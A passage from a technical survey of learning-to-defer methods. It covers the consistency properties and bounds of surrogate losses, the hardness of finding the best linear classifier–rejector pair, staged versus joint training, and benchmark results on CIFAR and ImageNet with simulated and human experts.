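The second step requires H to be closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a model's scores by any number gives another model in H. Linear models have this property, and so do standard networks whose last layer is linear, unless training limits the size of the weights. In the second clinic, the surrogate loss approaches zero without reaching it, but a small loss is enough, since a surrogate loss of 0.01 guarantees an error rate of at most 1%.

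The same multiplication ruins the Mozannar–Sontag loss. On a deferred case, − log q_y grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The new loss has two drawbacks. The classifier may perform poorly on deferred cases, so Mozannar and colleagues also test a version that adds an ordinary classification loss on all cases, but which is no longer realizable consistent. The loss is also non-convex in the scores, so training can stop at a local minimum. This is hard to avoid, because a convex loss that provably worked for linear models would contradict their proof that the linear problem is NP-hard.

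### One formula behind a family of losses

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that their loss is Bayes consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) took up the question by rewriting the deferral loss. Let c be the cost of deferring a case, between 0 and 1. If mistakes are all that matter, c is 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. Treat deferral as one more output that the system can give. The deferral loss on a case is then:

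1{output is a wrong label} + c · 1{output is deferral}

Deferral never equals the true label y. The event "output is deferral" is therefore the event "output is not y", minus the event "output is neither y nor deferral". The last of these is the same as "output is a wrong label". Substituting and collecting terms gives:

c · 1{output is not y} + (1 − c) · 1{output is neither y nor deferral}

The formula gives the correct loss in all three possible cases: 0 when the model predicts the true label, c + (1 − c) = 1 when it predicts a wrong label, and c when it defers.

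Each indicator now has a natural smooth replacement. If Ψ is a function that decreases to zero as its argument rises to 1, the surrogate is:

L = c · Ψ(q_y) + (1 − c) · Ψ(q_y + p)

Choosing Ψ(t) = − log t gives the loss of Mozannar and colleagues, apart from the factor of 2. Mao and colleagues also study Ψ(t) = (1 − t^s) / s, with s between 0 and 1, and Ψ(t) = 1 − t. They prove that every loss in this family is realizable consistent for classes closed under scaling. They also prove that these three choices are Bayes consistent, though for the first two the proof covers only one kind of expert.

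### Experts who know more than the model

For the logarithm, Mao and colleagues assume that the expert's answer is a fixed function of x. Such an expert cannot beat a classifier that predicts the most likely class. The theorem therefore does not cover experts with information beyond x, such as the one who handles type B cases in the first clinic.

The logarithmic loss is in fact not Bayes consistent for such experts. Suppose that two labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and that the expert is right 65% of the time on either label, thanks to information outside x. Deferring is the best choice. With two labels, q_1 + p equals 1 − q_2, so the average loss splits into separate parts for q_1 and q_2:

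− 0.21 log q_1 − 0.26 log(1 − q_1) − 0.14 log q_2 − 0.39 log(1 − q_2)

The minimum is at q_1 = 0.21 / 0.47 ≈ 0.447 and q_2 = 0.14 / 0.53 ≈ 0.264, which leaves 0.289 for deferral. The system therefore keeps the case and is right 60% of the time. It would start to defer only if the expert were right about 70% of the time. The error thus affects cases where the system and the expert are fairly close in accuracy. On type B cases, the loss still leads to deferral.

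Choosing Ψ(t) = 1 − t avoids the problem. The loss becomes 1 − q_y − (1 − c) · p, which is the average deferral loss of a system that chooses its action at random, with the outputs as probabilities. Such a system does best by putting all its probability on the best action, whatever the expert knows. Mao and colleagues' theorem for this choice covers any cost between 0 and 1, including consultation fees once the costs are rescaled to that range. However, the loss is almost flat wherever one output is close to 1, so a confidently wrong model receives little correction.

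This loss also limits the error when no system in H is perfect. Suppose the best system in H is wrong on 2% of cases. Multiplying its scores by a large number brings its surrogate loss close to 0.02, so the lowest surrogate loss in H is at most 0.02. By the same argument that produced the 2/3 above, the surrogate loss on every case is at least a third of the deferral loss. The system with the lowest surrogate loss is therefore wrong on at most 6% of cases. The logarithmic loss has no such guarantee, because multiplying the scores makes its value on the mistaken 2% grow without limit.

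### Bounds within a class, and the minimizability gap

Realizable consistency depends on the existence of a perfect system. An H-consistency bound applies to every distribution of cases and every model h in H:

[D(h) − D*] + M_D ≤ Γ( [S(h) − S*] + M_S )

D(h) is the deferral loss of h, and D* is the lowest deferral loss in H. S(h) and S* are the same quantities for the surrogate loss. Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0, usually a multiple of its argument or of its argument's square root. M_D and M_S are the minimizability gaps of the two losses.

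The minimizability gap is the extra average loss that comes from having to use one model for all inputs. It equals the lowest average loss that any single model in H can reach, minus the average loss when the best model in H is chosen separately at each input. The gap is never negative, and it is zero if H contains every function.

For the Mozannar–Sontag loss in the second clinic, the best linear model has an average surrogate loss of 1.887, using natural logarithms. If the clinic could use one linear model for adults and another for children, the average would be 1.214, which is 0.673 lower.

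Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, prove H-consistency bounds for a family of losses that includes the Mozannar–Sontag loss. With one expert, Γ(t) = 2√(2t). At the surrogate's minimum, S(h) − S* is zero, so only the gap of 0.673 remains, and the bound on the error rate is 2√(2 × 0.673) ≈ 2.32, or 232%. The actual error rate is 40%, but the bound is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

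This example shows why an H-consistency bound does not imply realizable consistency in deferral. In ordinary classification, the implication holds for standard losses and model classes closed under scaling. If some model makes no errors, multiplying its scores by ever larger constants sends the surrogate loss to zero, and the minimizability gap disappears. The Mozannar–Sontag loss cannot approach zero on cases that the expert gets right, because that would require the probabilities of the correct label and of deferral to both be close to one, so the gap can remain.

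Realizable consistency does not imply an H-consistency bound either, because it places no limit on the deferral loss when every system in H makes mistakes. The mixture loss that Mozannar and Sontag adapted from Madras and colleagues is realizable consistent, but a model of unlimited capacity trained with it defers too often. The loss is therefore not Bayes consistent, so it cannot have an H-consistency bound, which always implies Bayes consistency.

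### What "symmetric and complete" requires

Mao and colleagues prove their 2024 bounds for classes that are symmetric and complete. A class is complete if, at any single input, each score can take any real value. It is symmetric if, at any single input, the scores are the values of functions chosen independently from the same family. Linear models with a constant term meet both conditions, and so do ordinary neural networks, because changing the constants in the last layer can produce any set of scores at a chosen input.

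These conditions do not require a model to be flexible. A model that ignores x and gives every patient the same scores satisfies them, as long as those scores can take any value. The conditions apply to each input separately, but limited capacity matters when one model has to score many different inputs.

For these classes, the bound is the same inequality as the one for unlimited capacity, applied to models in H. The lowest loss in H cancels on each side because it appears once with a minus sign and once inside the gap. The left side is then the amount by which h falls short of the Bayes-optimal rule, and the right side depends on how far its surrogate loss is above the lowest value that any function could reach. The form with the gap separates the part of the shortfall that better training could remove from the part that comes from the class, but it does not make either part smaller.

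The gap differs from the usual measure of a class's limitations when the class is not complete, as with networks whose scores have a maximum size. In their 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues analyze a case with two labels, an exponential loss, and scores of at most Λ in absolute value. If the label is certain at every input, the gap is smaller than the usual measure by exactly e^(−Λ), which is about 0.05 for Λ = 3 and negligible for Λ = 10.

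### How much a small surrogate loss guarantees

For Ψ(t) = 1 − t and K classes, the 2024 paper by Mao and colleagues gives a bound with no square root:

[D(h) − D*] + M_D ≤ (K + 1) · ( [S(h) − S*] + M_S )

The constant comes from viewing the loss as a random choice of action. At a given input, the excess surrogate loss is the average shortfall of the actions, weighted by their outputs. The system takes the action with the highest output, which is at least 1 / (K + 1) when there are K + 1 actions. The chosen action therefore contributes at least 1 / (K + 1) of its shortfall to the average.

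Let t be the total in the last bracket. With three diagnoses, the deferral loss exceeds the Bayes-optimal level by at most 4t. In the first clinic, the best rule beats the expert alone by 4 percentage points, so the bound guarantees that a trained system also beats the expert only if t is below 0.01. With 1,000 classes, even t = 0.001 allows an excess of 100 points, which makes the bound useless.

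This calculation assumes the worst case, where the outputs are almost equal. If the highest output is at least 0.9 on every case, the same argument replaces K + 1 with 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, regardless of the number of classes. Developers can check the outputs on their own data, but not the gap, which is part of t and depends on unknown probabilities. Longer training does not reduce the gap, so the bound remains uninformative for a class of models that fits the problem badly.

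Bounds with a square root become tighter if the best choice is rarely close to the next best. In the first clinic, the best choice beats the next best by at least 5 percentage points on every type of case. The avoidable loss at any input is then either zero or at least 0.05, so it is at most its own square divided by 0.05. For the asymmetric softmax, whose bound is √(2t) at each input, the avoidable loss is therefore at most 2t / 0.05 = 40t. A surrogate loss within 0.0002 of its minimum then guarantees an error rate within 0.8 points of the best, compared with 2 points under the square-root bound.

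Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend this idea to distributions where close contests occur but become rare as the margin shrinks. The power of t in the bound then lies between 1/2 and 1. Their theorem also assumes that some system in H does as well as the Bayes-optimal rule, which may not hold when H contains only small models.

### Several experts with different costs

A hospital might choose among several doctors with different fees and skills. Let c_j be the cost of sending a case to expert j, such as a fee plus 1 if the expert is wrong. The 2023 losses add one term for each expert. With J experts, the logarithmic version has Γ(t) = (J + 1) · √(2t), so the bound at t = 0.001 is about 9 points for one expert and 22 points for four. As with one expert, these losses are not realizable consistent.

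To obtain realizable consistency, Mao and colleagues extended the rewriting of the deferral loss in 2025:

(Σ c_j + 1 − J) · 1{output is not y} + Σ (1 − c_j) · 1{output is neither y nor expert j}

With two or more experts, the first bracket can be negative. For example, it equals −1 if two experts are both right and charge no fee. With the logarithm, the loss then contains + log q_y, which the model can push towards minus infinity by shrinking the output for the true label. The theorem on realizable consistency therefore requires a Ψ that stays finite at zero, which rules out the logarithm.

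With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the loss is again the average cost of a random choice, now among K + J actions, and the constant in the bound becomes K + J. With ten classes and four experts, the excess is at most 14t. The loss is still realizable consistent, and it has an H-consistency bound, so it is also Bayes consistent.

Many organisations start with a classifier that they cannot retrain. In this two-stage setting, the classifier counts as one of the J experts, and training affects only the choice among them. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* gives losses for this setting that are realizable consistent if every cost is constant. This guarantee does not cover the usual case, where the cost depends on whether the expert is right.

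In their 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues close this gap for a choice between two parties, such as a classifier and one doctor. If r is the doctor's score minus the classifier's, their loss is:

L = c_1 · Φ(−r) + c_2 · Φ(r)

Here c_1 is the cost of the doctor's answer and c_2 the cost of the classifier's. Φ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss. When only the doctor is wrong, the loss falls as r falls, which moves the case towards the classifier. When only the classifier is wrong, the loss falls as r rises.

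The loss is realizable consistent, but its bound depends on Φ. For the logistic loss, the bound divides t by the sum of the lowest possible costs. If both parties can be right at no cost, that sum is zero and the bound places no limit on the excess deferral loss. The hinge loss, Φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), has a linear bound with no such division, so the excess deferral loss is at most t.

With three or more parties, the two-stage theorems need a much stronger assumption. If costs count only mistakes, they require that at most one party is right on any case. This could hold for specialists who each recognise a different set of classes, but not for a panel of competent doctors. If three doctors are each right on 90% of cases, for example, any two of them are both right on at least 80%.

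### Choosing an expert and their information together

The number of actions grows further if the system also chooses what extra information to acquire for the expert. A natural design multiplies two losses, one for choosing the expert and one for choosing the information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* proves that this design can fail even when the model has unlimited capacity.

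In the paper's example, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But with exponential losses, the product ranks each expert by twice the square root of its two costs multiplied together. The first expert's high cost with advice raises its score to 0.60, even though nobody would use that option. The second expert's score is 0.40, so the system chooses the second.

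Treating each pair of an expert and an information source as a single action restores Bayes consistency because the loss then has the general cost-sensitive form that Mozannar and Sontag used. The proof again requires a model that can represent any function.

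## What limited data and computing time allow

Every clinic has a limited number of past cases and limited computing time, but the theorems about surrogate losses account for neither limit. Researchers still dispute whether to train the classifier and rejector together or one after the other, and both limits affect that choice.

### How many cases deferral needs

Mozannar and Sontag proved a generalisation bound, which limits how far a system chosen on past cases can fall short on new ones. It covers yes-or-no labels. Suppose that developers search a class H of classifiers and a class R of rejectors for the pair (ĥ, r̂) that makes the fewest mistakes, as a system, on n past cases. Let (h*, r*) be the pair in those classes with the lowest deferral loss over the whole distribution, and let e be the expert's error rate. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

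L(ĥ, r̂) ≤ L(h*, r*) + Rad_n(H) + Rad_n(R) + Rad_{ne/2}(R) + 2√(log(2/δ) / (2n)) + (e/2) · exp(−ne/8)

Rad_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of functions fits noise. It is calculated by assigning random labels to n cases, choosing the function in the class that best matches them, and taking the average share of agreements minus disagreements. The complexity is 1 if the class can match any labels, and close to 0 if it can barely beat chance. A class that fits noise easily can look good on past cases by luck. Rad_n(H) accounts for this luck in the choice of classifier, and Rad_n(R) in the choice of which cases to keep.

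The term Rad_{ne/2}(R) is specific to deferral. A deferred case adds to the loss only when the expert gets it wrong, so only the expert's mistakes provide evidence about bad deferrals. A sample of n cases contains about ne such mistakes, and the proof requires at least half that many. The last term accounts for the chance that a sample contains fewer, and the square-root term accounts for the general risk that a sample is unrepresentative.

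Suppose a clinic uses linear models with ten features, and its expert is wrong on 15.5% of cases, as in the first clinic. With a million past cases and 95% confidence, a standard estimate of the complexities gives 1.7 percentage points for the classifier, 1.7 for the rejector, 5.3 for the expert term and 0.3 for the square root. The system's error rate is then within about 9 points of the best achievable. With 10,000 cases, the bound is 68 points, which is useless.

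Plain rejection has a smaller bound because every rejected case carries the same known penalty c, so the expert term becomes c · Rad_n(R). For c = 0.155, this term is under 0.3 points and the total bound is 3.8. Mozannar and Sontag take the difference as evidence that deferral needs more data, since its rejector must also learn where the expert makes mistakes.

Much of this difference comes from a loose step in the proof, which multiplies the expert term by the share of cases the expert gets wrong and then drops that factor. Keeping it would reduce the term from 5.3 points to about 0.8. Dropping it loosens the bound most when the expert is very accurate. An expert who is wrong once in 1,000 cases makes about ten mistakes in 10,000, so the term is Rad_5(R). A linear rejector with ten features can usually match any labels on five cases, which makes the term 1 and the bound meaningless, even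 though deferring every case would give an error rate of 0.1%.

### Why the best linear pair is hard to find

The bound applies to the classifier and rejector that together make the fewest mistakes on past cases, but finding that pair may take a computer too long. Without deferral, if some linear classifier makes no mistakes, linear programming finds one quickly. Mozannar and colleagues proved that deferral makes the problem harder. Even when a linear classifier and a linear rejector exist that together make no mistakes, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear pair that beats the 50% error rate of coin flips by any fixed margin, unless NP = RP. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP = RP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most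 computer scientists doubt.

The proof starts from a problem that Khot and Saket showed to be hard in 2011. Suppose that patients are ill exactly when two linear tests, g_1 and g_2, are both positive. The task is to find two such tests from a list of patients and their diagnoses. Mozannar and colleagues turn this into a deferral problem by adding an expert who calls everyone healthy. The classifier is g_1, and the rejector sends patients with a negative g_2 to the expert, who correctly calls them healthy. The other patients are ill exactly when g_1 is positive, so the classifier is right about them too. Any pair of tests makes the same mistakes as the matching classifier and rejector, so a fast algorithm for deferral would also solve the two-test problem.

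This is a worst-case result. It requires the algorithm to return linear models, and it allows any distribution of cases and any number of features. A problem with only two features, such as the second clinic's, is easy because a computer can try every way of dividing the patients with straight lines.

The problem remains hard even with a consistent loss, because consistency is about where the loss has its minimum and not about how long it takes to find a good system, which is what the theorem addresses. For linear models, a computer can quickly minimize the Mozannar–Sontag loss, but in the second clinic that minimum is the wrong system. The realizable-consistent loss of Mozannar and colleagues has its minimum in the right place, but training may not reach it. In their simulated linear problems, ordinary training did reach zero errors on the training cases, so typical data may be much easier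 than the worst case.

### An exact method for moderate sizes

Mozannar and colleagues also give a method that finds the best linear pair for the training cases, however long that takes. The method is a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear expression under linear constraints and restricts some variables to whole numbers. For each case i, the variable r_i is 1 if the system defers, and t_i is 1 if the classifier is wrong. The classifier's contribution to the loss, (1 − r_i) · t_i, is not linear, but because both variables are 0 or 1, it equals max(0, t_i − r_i), which linear constraints can express.

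Further constraints link r_i and t_i to the weights of the two linear models, on the assumption that no training case lies too close to either model's boundary. With n cases and d features, the program has 2n whole-number variables, n + 2d continuous variables and 4n main constraints. Developers can add more constraints, such as a cap on the share of deferred cases or equal error rates for two groups of patients.

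Mozannar and colleagues ran the program with a commercial solver on simulated problems with up to 5,000 cases and 30 features, and with 1,000 cases and up to 500 features. Average running times stayed below two hours, and the number of cases was the main bottleneck. All these problems had a perfect solution, which may make them easier to solve than real ones.

In a simulation where no perfect solution existed, the lowest possible error rate was 7.5%. With 1,000 training cases, the program had an error rate of 11.2% on new cases, compared with 17.8% for the realizable-consistent loss and 21.4% for the best earlier method. Exact optimisation therefore reduced the error rate by more than 6 points relative to the realizable-consistent loss. If the solver did find the best pair for the training cases, the remaining 3.7-point gap to the lowest possible rate came from limited data.

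The program also has a generalisation bound, but it is very weak at the problem sizes the solver can handle. With 5,000 cases, 30 features, weights limited to 1 and the first clinic's expert, the bound allows the true error rate to exceed the training error rate by more than 600 percentage points.

### The case for joint training

Developers can avoid the joint search for a classifier and rejector by fitting them separately, in stages. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, distinguishes this staged learning from joint learning, which fits both together. In the usual staged method, developers first train the classifier for the highest accuracy over all cases, then train the rejector to choose between that classifier and the expert.

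Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, studied how much accuracy this costs when data are unlimited and every step finds its exact optimum. Their answer depends on the VC dimension of each class, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For linear models with a constant term, it is the number of features plus one. Let d_H and d_R be the VC dimensions of the classifiers and rejectors. For yes-or-no labels, they prove that:

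1 / (d_H + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d_R / d_H

Δ is the largest gap in deferral loss between staged and joint training over all distributions and experts, for the most favourable pair of classes with dimensions d_H and d_R. The lower limit therefore applies to every pair with those dimensions. For linear classifiers with ten features, staged training is at least 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points, worse for some distribution and expert. The upper limit applies only to the most favourable pair. If d_H is 1,000 and d_R is 10, that pair loses at most 1 percentage point from staged training, but a developer's own pair could lose more.

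The second clinic shows how the gap arises. The most accurate linear classifier is right about all the adults and half of the children, for example those with a low marker. The best rejector for this classifier sends the other children, who make up 20% of patients, to the expert. The expert is right about half of them, so the system's error rate is 10%. Joint training with an exact search would find the system with no errors, which defers the adults and uses the classifier only for children.

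As with unlimited capacity, this advantage disappears if H contains a classifier that makes the best possible prediction for every input, because developers can then train that classifier without knowing anything about the expert.

Joint training may also make better use of small datasets. Mozannar and Sontag trained systems to sort photographs into ten classes, with a simulated expert who knew five of them. With 2,000 training images, training with their joint loss gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for a staged method that had to train two networks. With all 50,000 images, the difference was about 1 percentage point.

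### The case for finishing the classifier first

Joint training runs into trouble when the expert charges a fee. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the fee then changes what the classifier learns. If c is the fee, a common form of the Mozannar–Sontag loss rewards the model for giving some output to every label, including the wrong ones. Suppose that there are K labels and the expert is certain to be wrong on a case. The best output for label i is then:

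q_i = (η_i + c) / (1 + K · c)

where η_i is the label's true probability. With 100 labels and a fee of 0.1, a label that is certain to be correct should get an output of only 0.10, and every other label should get 0.009. The order is still right, so the loss is still consistent, but a model trained on limited data can easily confuse outputs that are so close together. In an experiment with 100 image classes and a larger network as the expert, the classifier's accuracy fell markedly as the fee rose, even on its own training images.

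Narasimhan and colleagues avoid this by leaving the fee out of the classifier's training. Their simplest method estimates the probability of each label and the expert's error rate, and then defers when the classifier's estimated error rate is at least the expert's plus the fee. Changing the fee requires no retraining. They prove that:

excess loss ≤ (1 + c) · (average error in the label probabilities) + 2 · (average error in the expert's error rate)

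The error in the label probabilities is the sum of the absolute errors over all labels. If this error averages 0.02, the estimate of the expert's error rate is off by 0.03 on average, and the fee is 0.05, then the system is within 8.1 points of the Bayes-optimal rule. The second method freezes the classifier and trains only a rejector, so the fee affects only the rejector.

Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, start from a classifier that is too expensive to retrain, such as a large language model. Let t_1 be the amount by which the classifier's training loss exceeds its minimum, and t_2 the same amount for the rejector. With logistic losses and one expert, whose answers cost nothing when right, their bound is:

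excess deferral loss ≤ √(2 · t_1) + 2√(2 · t_2)

If both amounts are 0.0002, the system is within 6 points of the best. This version of the bound assumes that the model classes can reach the lowest possible losses. A classifier that does so is already the best possible at every input, so joint training cannot improve on it. The guarantee of realizable consistency requires a constant cost of deferral, so it does not cover cases like the second clinic, where the cost depends on whether the expert is right.

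The density-ratio losses of Soen and colleagues also use a fixed classifier. They give each training case one weight for the classifier and one for the expert. With the simplest loss, the weight is 1 if the prediction is right and smaller if it is wrong. The rejector learns the ratio of the classifier's average weight to the expert's at each input, and the system defers when that ratio is low enough.

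However, a fee sets a minimum difference between two accuracies, not a ratio. Penalising the two parties' mistakes differently can still make the two rules agree. For example, weighting the expert's mistakes by 0.135 and the classifier's by 0.171 makes the rule correct for a fee of 0.05. Soen and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the excess loss is at most a constant times the square root of the rejector's excess training loss. The guarantee holds for one fee at a time. For other measures of error, their bound has an extra term that generally does not disappear when labels are uncertain.

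A rejector trained afterwards also needs the expert's successes to be predictable from x. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies systems that pass cases from one model to another. When the second model's answers are hard to predict, a trained rejector may do little more than defer the cases where the first model is least confident. In the first clinic, that would send type C cases to an expert who is worse at them.

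These results are compatible with the bound of Charusaie and colleagues because the standards of comparison differ. Soen and colleagues compare a rejector with the best one for the same classifier. By that standard, the staged system in the second clinic is perfect, despite its error rate of 10%. Narasimhan and colleagues compare with the Bayes-optimal rule, but their bound includes the classifier's errors in estimating probabilities, which stay large if the model is too simple. The theory therefore favours joint training when a simple classifier must specialise to do well, provided that the developers have enough expert answers and can solve the harder optimisation problem. It favours a separate rejector when the classifier is already close to the best possible. High or frequently changing fees are another reason to train the rejector separately.

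### When few cases carry expert labels

Hospitals often have many cases with a known diagnosis but few that also include the answer of the doctor who will receive deferrals. A staged method can train its classifier on all the diagnosed cases, while standard joint training can use only those with the doctor's answer.

Charusaie and colleagues compared staged and joint training when the classifier class H contains the best possible classifier. Their bound for each method includes a term for the complexity of H, which depends on the number of cases without expert answers in staged training and the number with them in joint training. For a hospital that has 100,000 cases without expert answers and 1,000 with them, and uses linear models with ten features, this term is 35 points under joint training and 5 under staged training.

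The rejector still has to learn from the 1,000 cases. Its main term in each method's bound is 70 points, so neither bound is informative. For both methods, the number of expert answers needed to come within ε of the best system grows roughly as 1/ε². Halving the gap to the best system therefore takes about four times as many expert answers, however many other cases the hospital has.

Developers can also fill in missing expert answers with predictions. Mozannar and Sontag had 5,000 images with expert answers simulated from human annotations and 50,000 without. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the expert would be wrong, used it to label the other 50,000, and then trained jointly on all the images. The system was right on 96.3% of new images, compared with 95.1% for a staged method and 95.2% for the expert alone. Joint training can therefore outperform staged training even when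 expert answers are scarce, although the generalisation bounds above do not cover training on predicted answers.

Another option is to choose which cases to show the expert. Charusaie and colleagues designed a method, backed by a proof, that first locates the boundary of the region where the expert makes mistakes, and then fits a classifier and rejector to it. Suppose, for example, that an expert is always right about patients below some age and always wrong about older ones. If the hospital has 1,000 patients of different ages, it can find the cutoff by asking the expert about the patient of median age, and then repeatedly halving the range that remains. This takes about ten answers. If the hospital chose patients at random, it would usually still be unsure about some patients near the cutoff after a hundred answers. Real experts are less predictable, so the hospital would have to ask about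 several patients of similar age to estimate how often the expert is right.

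## Benchmark tests of losses with proved consistency

Bayes consistency is a guarantee about perfect training on unlimited data. To compare the losses in practice, researchers train the same network with each loss, pair it with the same expert and measure the system's accuracy on new cases. Most tests use small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has similar images in 100 classes. Neither dataset includes expert answers, so researchers usually write a program that simulates the expert.

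### The first tests, with one expert

Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was always right on the first k classes and guessed at random on the others. They deliberately used a weak classifier, which was right on 90.5% of images by itself, while a tuned version can reach 96.2%. Their main comparison was with the staged method described earlier, which they call the confidence baseline. Their loss beat it by 1.0 point on average across the values of k. The gap was much wider with only 2,000 training images, where their loss scored 70.1% and the baseline scored 62.3%.

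These results provide little evidence about the value of consistency, because the confidence baseline is consistent too. Mozannar and Sontag also tested a rejector trained only to recognise the classes the expert knew, which is what the Bayes-optimal rule would do here. With an imperfect classifier and limited data, this imitation of the optimal rule did 1.9 points worse than their loss, because it ignored how confident the classifier was.

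The advantage was similar on CIFAR-100, averaging 1.6 points when the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the classes. Outside that range, the two methods performed about equally.

Mozannar and Sontag also tested their system with human answers from CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty crowdworkers' answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. They drew one answer per image at random. Their system was right on 96.3% of images and the confidence baseline on 95.1%, but their system classified only 52% of images without asking a person, compared with 79% for the baseline. It therefore sent 28 more images per hundred to people and made 1.2 fewer mistakes, or 0.043 fewer mistakes per extra question. If each question counted as more than 0.043 of a mistake, the baseline would rank higher, although neither system was trained with a penalty for asking.

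Mozannar and Sontag's system and the baseline were nearly equal on a dataset of tweets, with accuracies of 92.9% and 92.4%. People had labelled the 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the simulated expert was less reliable on those in African-American English. A system with access to the expert's error rates and each tweet's dialect reached only 93.2%, so neither method had much room to improve.

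There was also a large difference between groups that overall accuracy did not show. The gap between the dialects in wrongly flagged tweets was 3 percentage points for an expert who was equally reliable on both, 23 for the classifier alone, and 45 for the confidence baseline, which combined the expert and the classifier.

### How a fee weakens the classifier

These tests had no consultation fee. Narasimhan and colleagues found that a fee makes the loss reward wrong labels, so the classifier underfits, meaning it does badly even on its own training images. The weights in the cost-sensitive loss show how strong this effect is.

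Suppose there are 100 classes, the fee is 0.1 and the expert is wrong. Deferring costs 1.1, which makes it the worst action. The true class costs nothing, so its weight is 1.1. Each wrong class costs 1, so its weight is 0.1, and the 99 wrong classes have a combined weight of 9.9. Wrong classes therefore receive nine tenths of the training weight on this image.

If the loss sets the highest cost separately for each case, as Mozannar and Sontag's original version does, this happens only when the expert is wrong. Unfortunately, those are the cases where the system most needs a good classifier. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, calculated the overall effect. If the expert is right with probability a, there are K classes and the fee is c, the lead of the best class over any other shrinks by a factor of:

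1 + (1 − c) · a + K · c · (1 − a)

For an expert who is right 75% of the time and a fee of 0.1, the factor is about 1.9 with ten classes and 4.2 with 100. Without a fee, it would be 1.75 in both cases.

Liu and colleagues' repair credits the fee to one class instead of all of them, which is possible because the Bayes-optimal rule compares deferral only with the best class. The best class is unknown during training, so they use the one the network currently ranks highest. In the example above, once the network ranks the true class first, that class has a weight of 1.1 and the other 99 have none. Liu and colleagues proved that the repaired versions of the Mozannar–Sontag, one-versus-all and asymmetric softmax losses are still consistent.

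They tested the repair on CIFAR-100 with an expert who was right 94% of the time on half of the classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the total loss, including fees, in mistakes per 100 images:

| Fee | Mozannar–Sontag | Repaired | One-versus-all | Repaired | Asymmetric softmax | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.7 |
| 0.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 | 31.5 | 23.6 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
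| 0.3 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 42.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 23.2 |
| 0.4 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 50.7 | 25.2 | 35.1 | 23.4 |

Most of the damage came from mistakes rather than fees. At a fee of 0.4, the unrepaired Mozannar–Sontag system deferred 13% of images, which added about 5 of its 35.3 points. Mistakes accounted for the other 30, compared with about 20 for the repaired version. On CIFAR-10, where the formula predicts a smaller effect, the repair lowered the total by 4 points at the same fee.

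Even the repaired systems may do worse than a classifier that never defers. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier of the same type had an error rate of 20.7% on CIFAR-100. The training set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but every repaired system in the table had a total loss higher than this error rate once the fee reached 0.2. A Bayes-optimal system could never do worse than its own classifier, since it can always use the classifier's prediction instead of deferring.

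Narasimhan and colleagues tested their repairs, which keep the fee out of the classifier's training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The expert was a bigger network trained on only some of the classes. The repaired methods beat the unrepaired losses at most levels of deferral, especially when the system deferred few images. At high fees, the unrepaired losses did much worse than a classifier that never deferred.

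### Adding experts can lower accuracy

An ideal system never gets worse when it gains an expert, because it can ignore the new one. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that trained systems often do get worse, even without a fee for deferring. Its experiments used ImageNet and simulated specialists in dog breeds. Each specialist was right 85% of the time on five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As the number of specialists rose from 4 to 20, the error rate increased from 42.7% to 48.0% with the Mozannar–Sontag loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-versus-all loss. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) had derived both multi-expert losses and proved them consistent.

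For the Mozannar–Sontag loss, the explanation is similar to the one for fees, because each added expert shrinks the class outputs. With twenty experts who are each right on at least 75% of dogs, the loss divides the true probabilities by at least 16, so even a breed the network could identify with certainty should get an output of at most about 0.06.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline of the one-versus-all loss to the same flattening, but this is less convincing because the best outputs of that loss are the true probabilities, however many experts there are. A more likely cause is that all the outputs share one network. The loss adds a full-weight yes-or-no prediction task for each expert, so training with many experts can shift the shared layers away from recognising images and towards predicting whether each expert will be correct.

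Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on each case. With 20 dog specialists, its error rate was 41.3% when built on the Mozannar–Sontag loss and 42.3% when built on the one-versus-all loss. It also helped on two sets of microscope images with answers from real experts. On one of them, MiceBone, going from two experts to eight raised the error rate of the Mozannar–Sontag loss from 15.2% to 16.7% but lowered PiCCE's from 15.2% to 13.4%. The proof that PiCCE is consistent assumes that adding the most accurate expert to any group raises the chance that somebody in it is right by more than adding any other expert would.

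### Five consistent losses and a growing pool

In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil and colleagues examined how consistent losses affect training before the network reaches the minimum. They compared the multi-expert Mozannar–Sontag, one-versus-all and asymmetric softmax losses, PiCCE, and the linear loss that Mao and colleagues analysed in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), and found that each has a different weakness.

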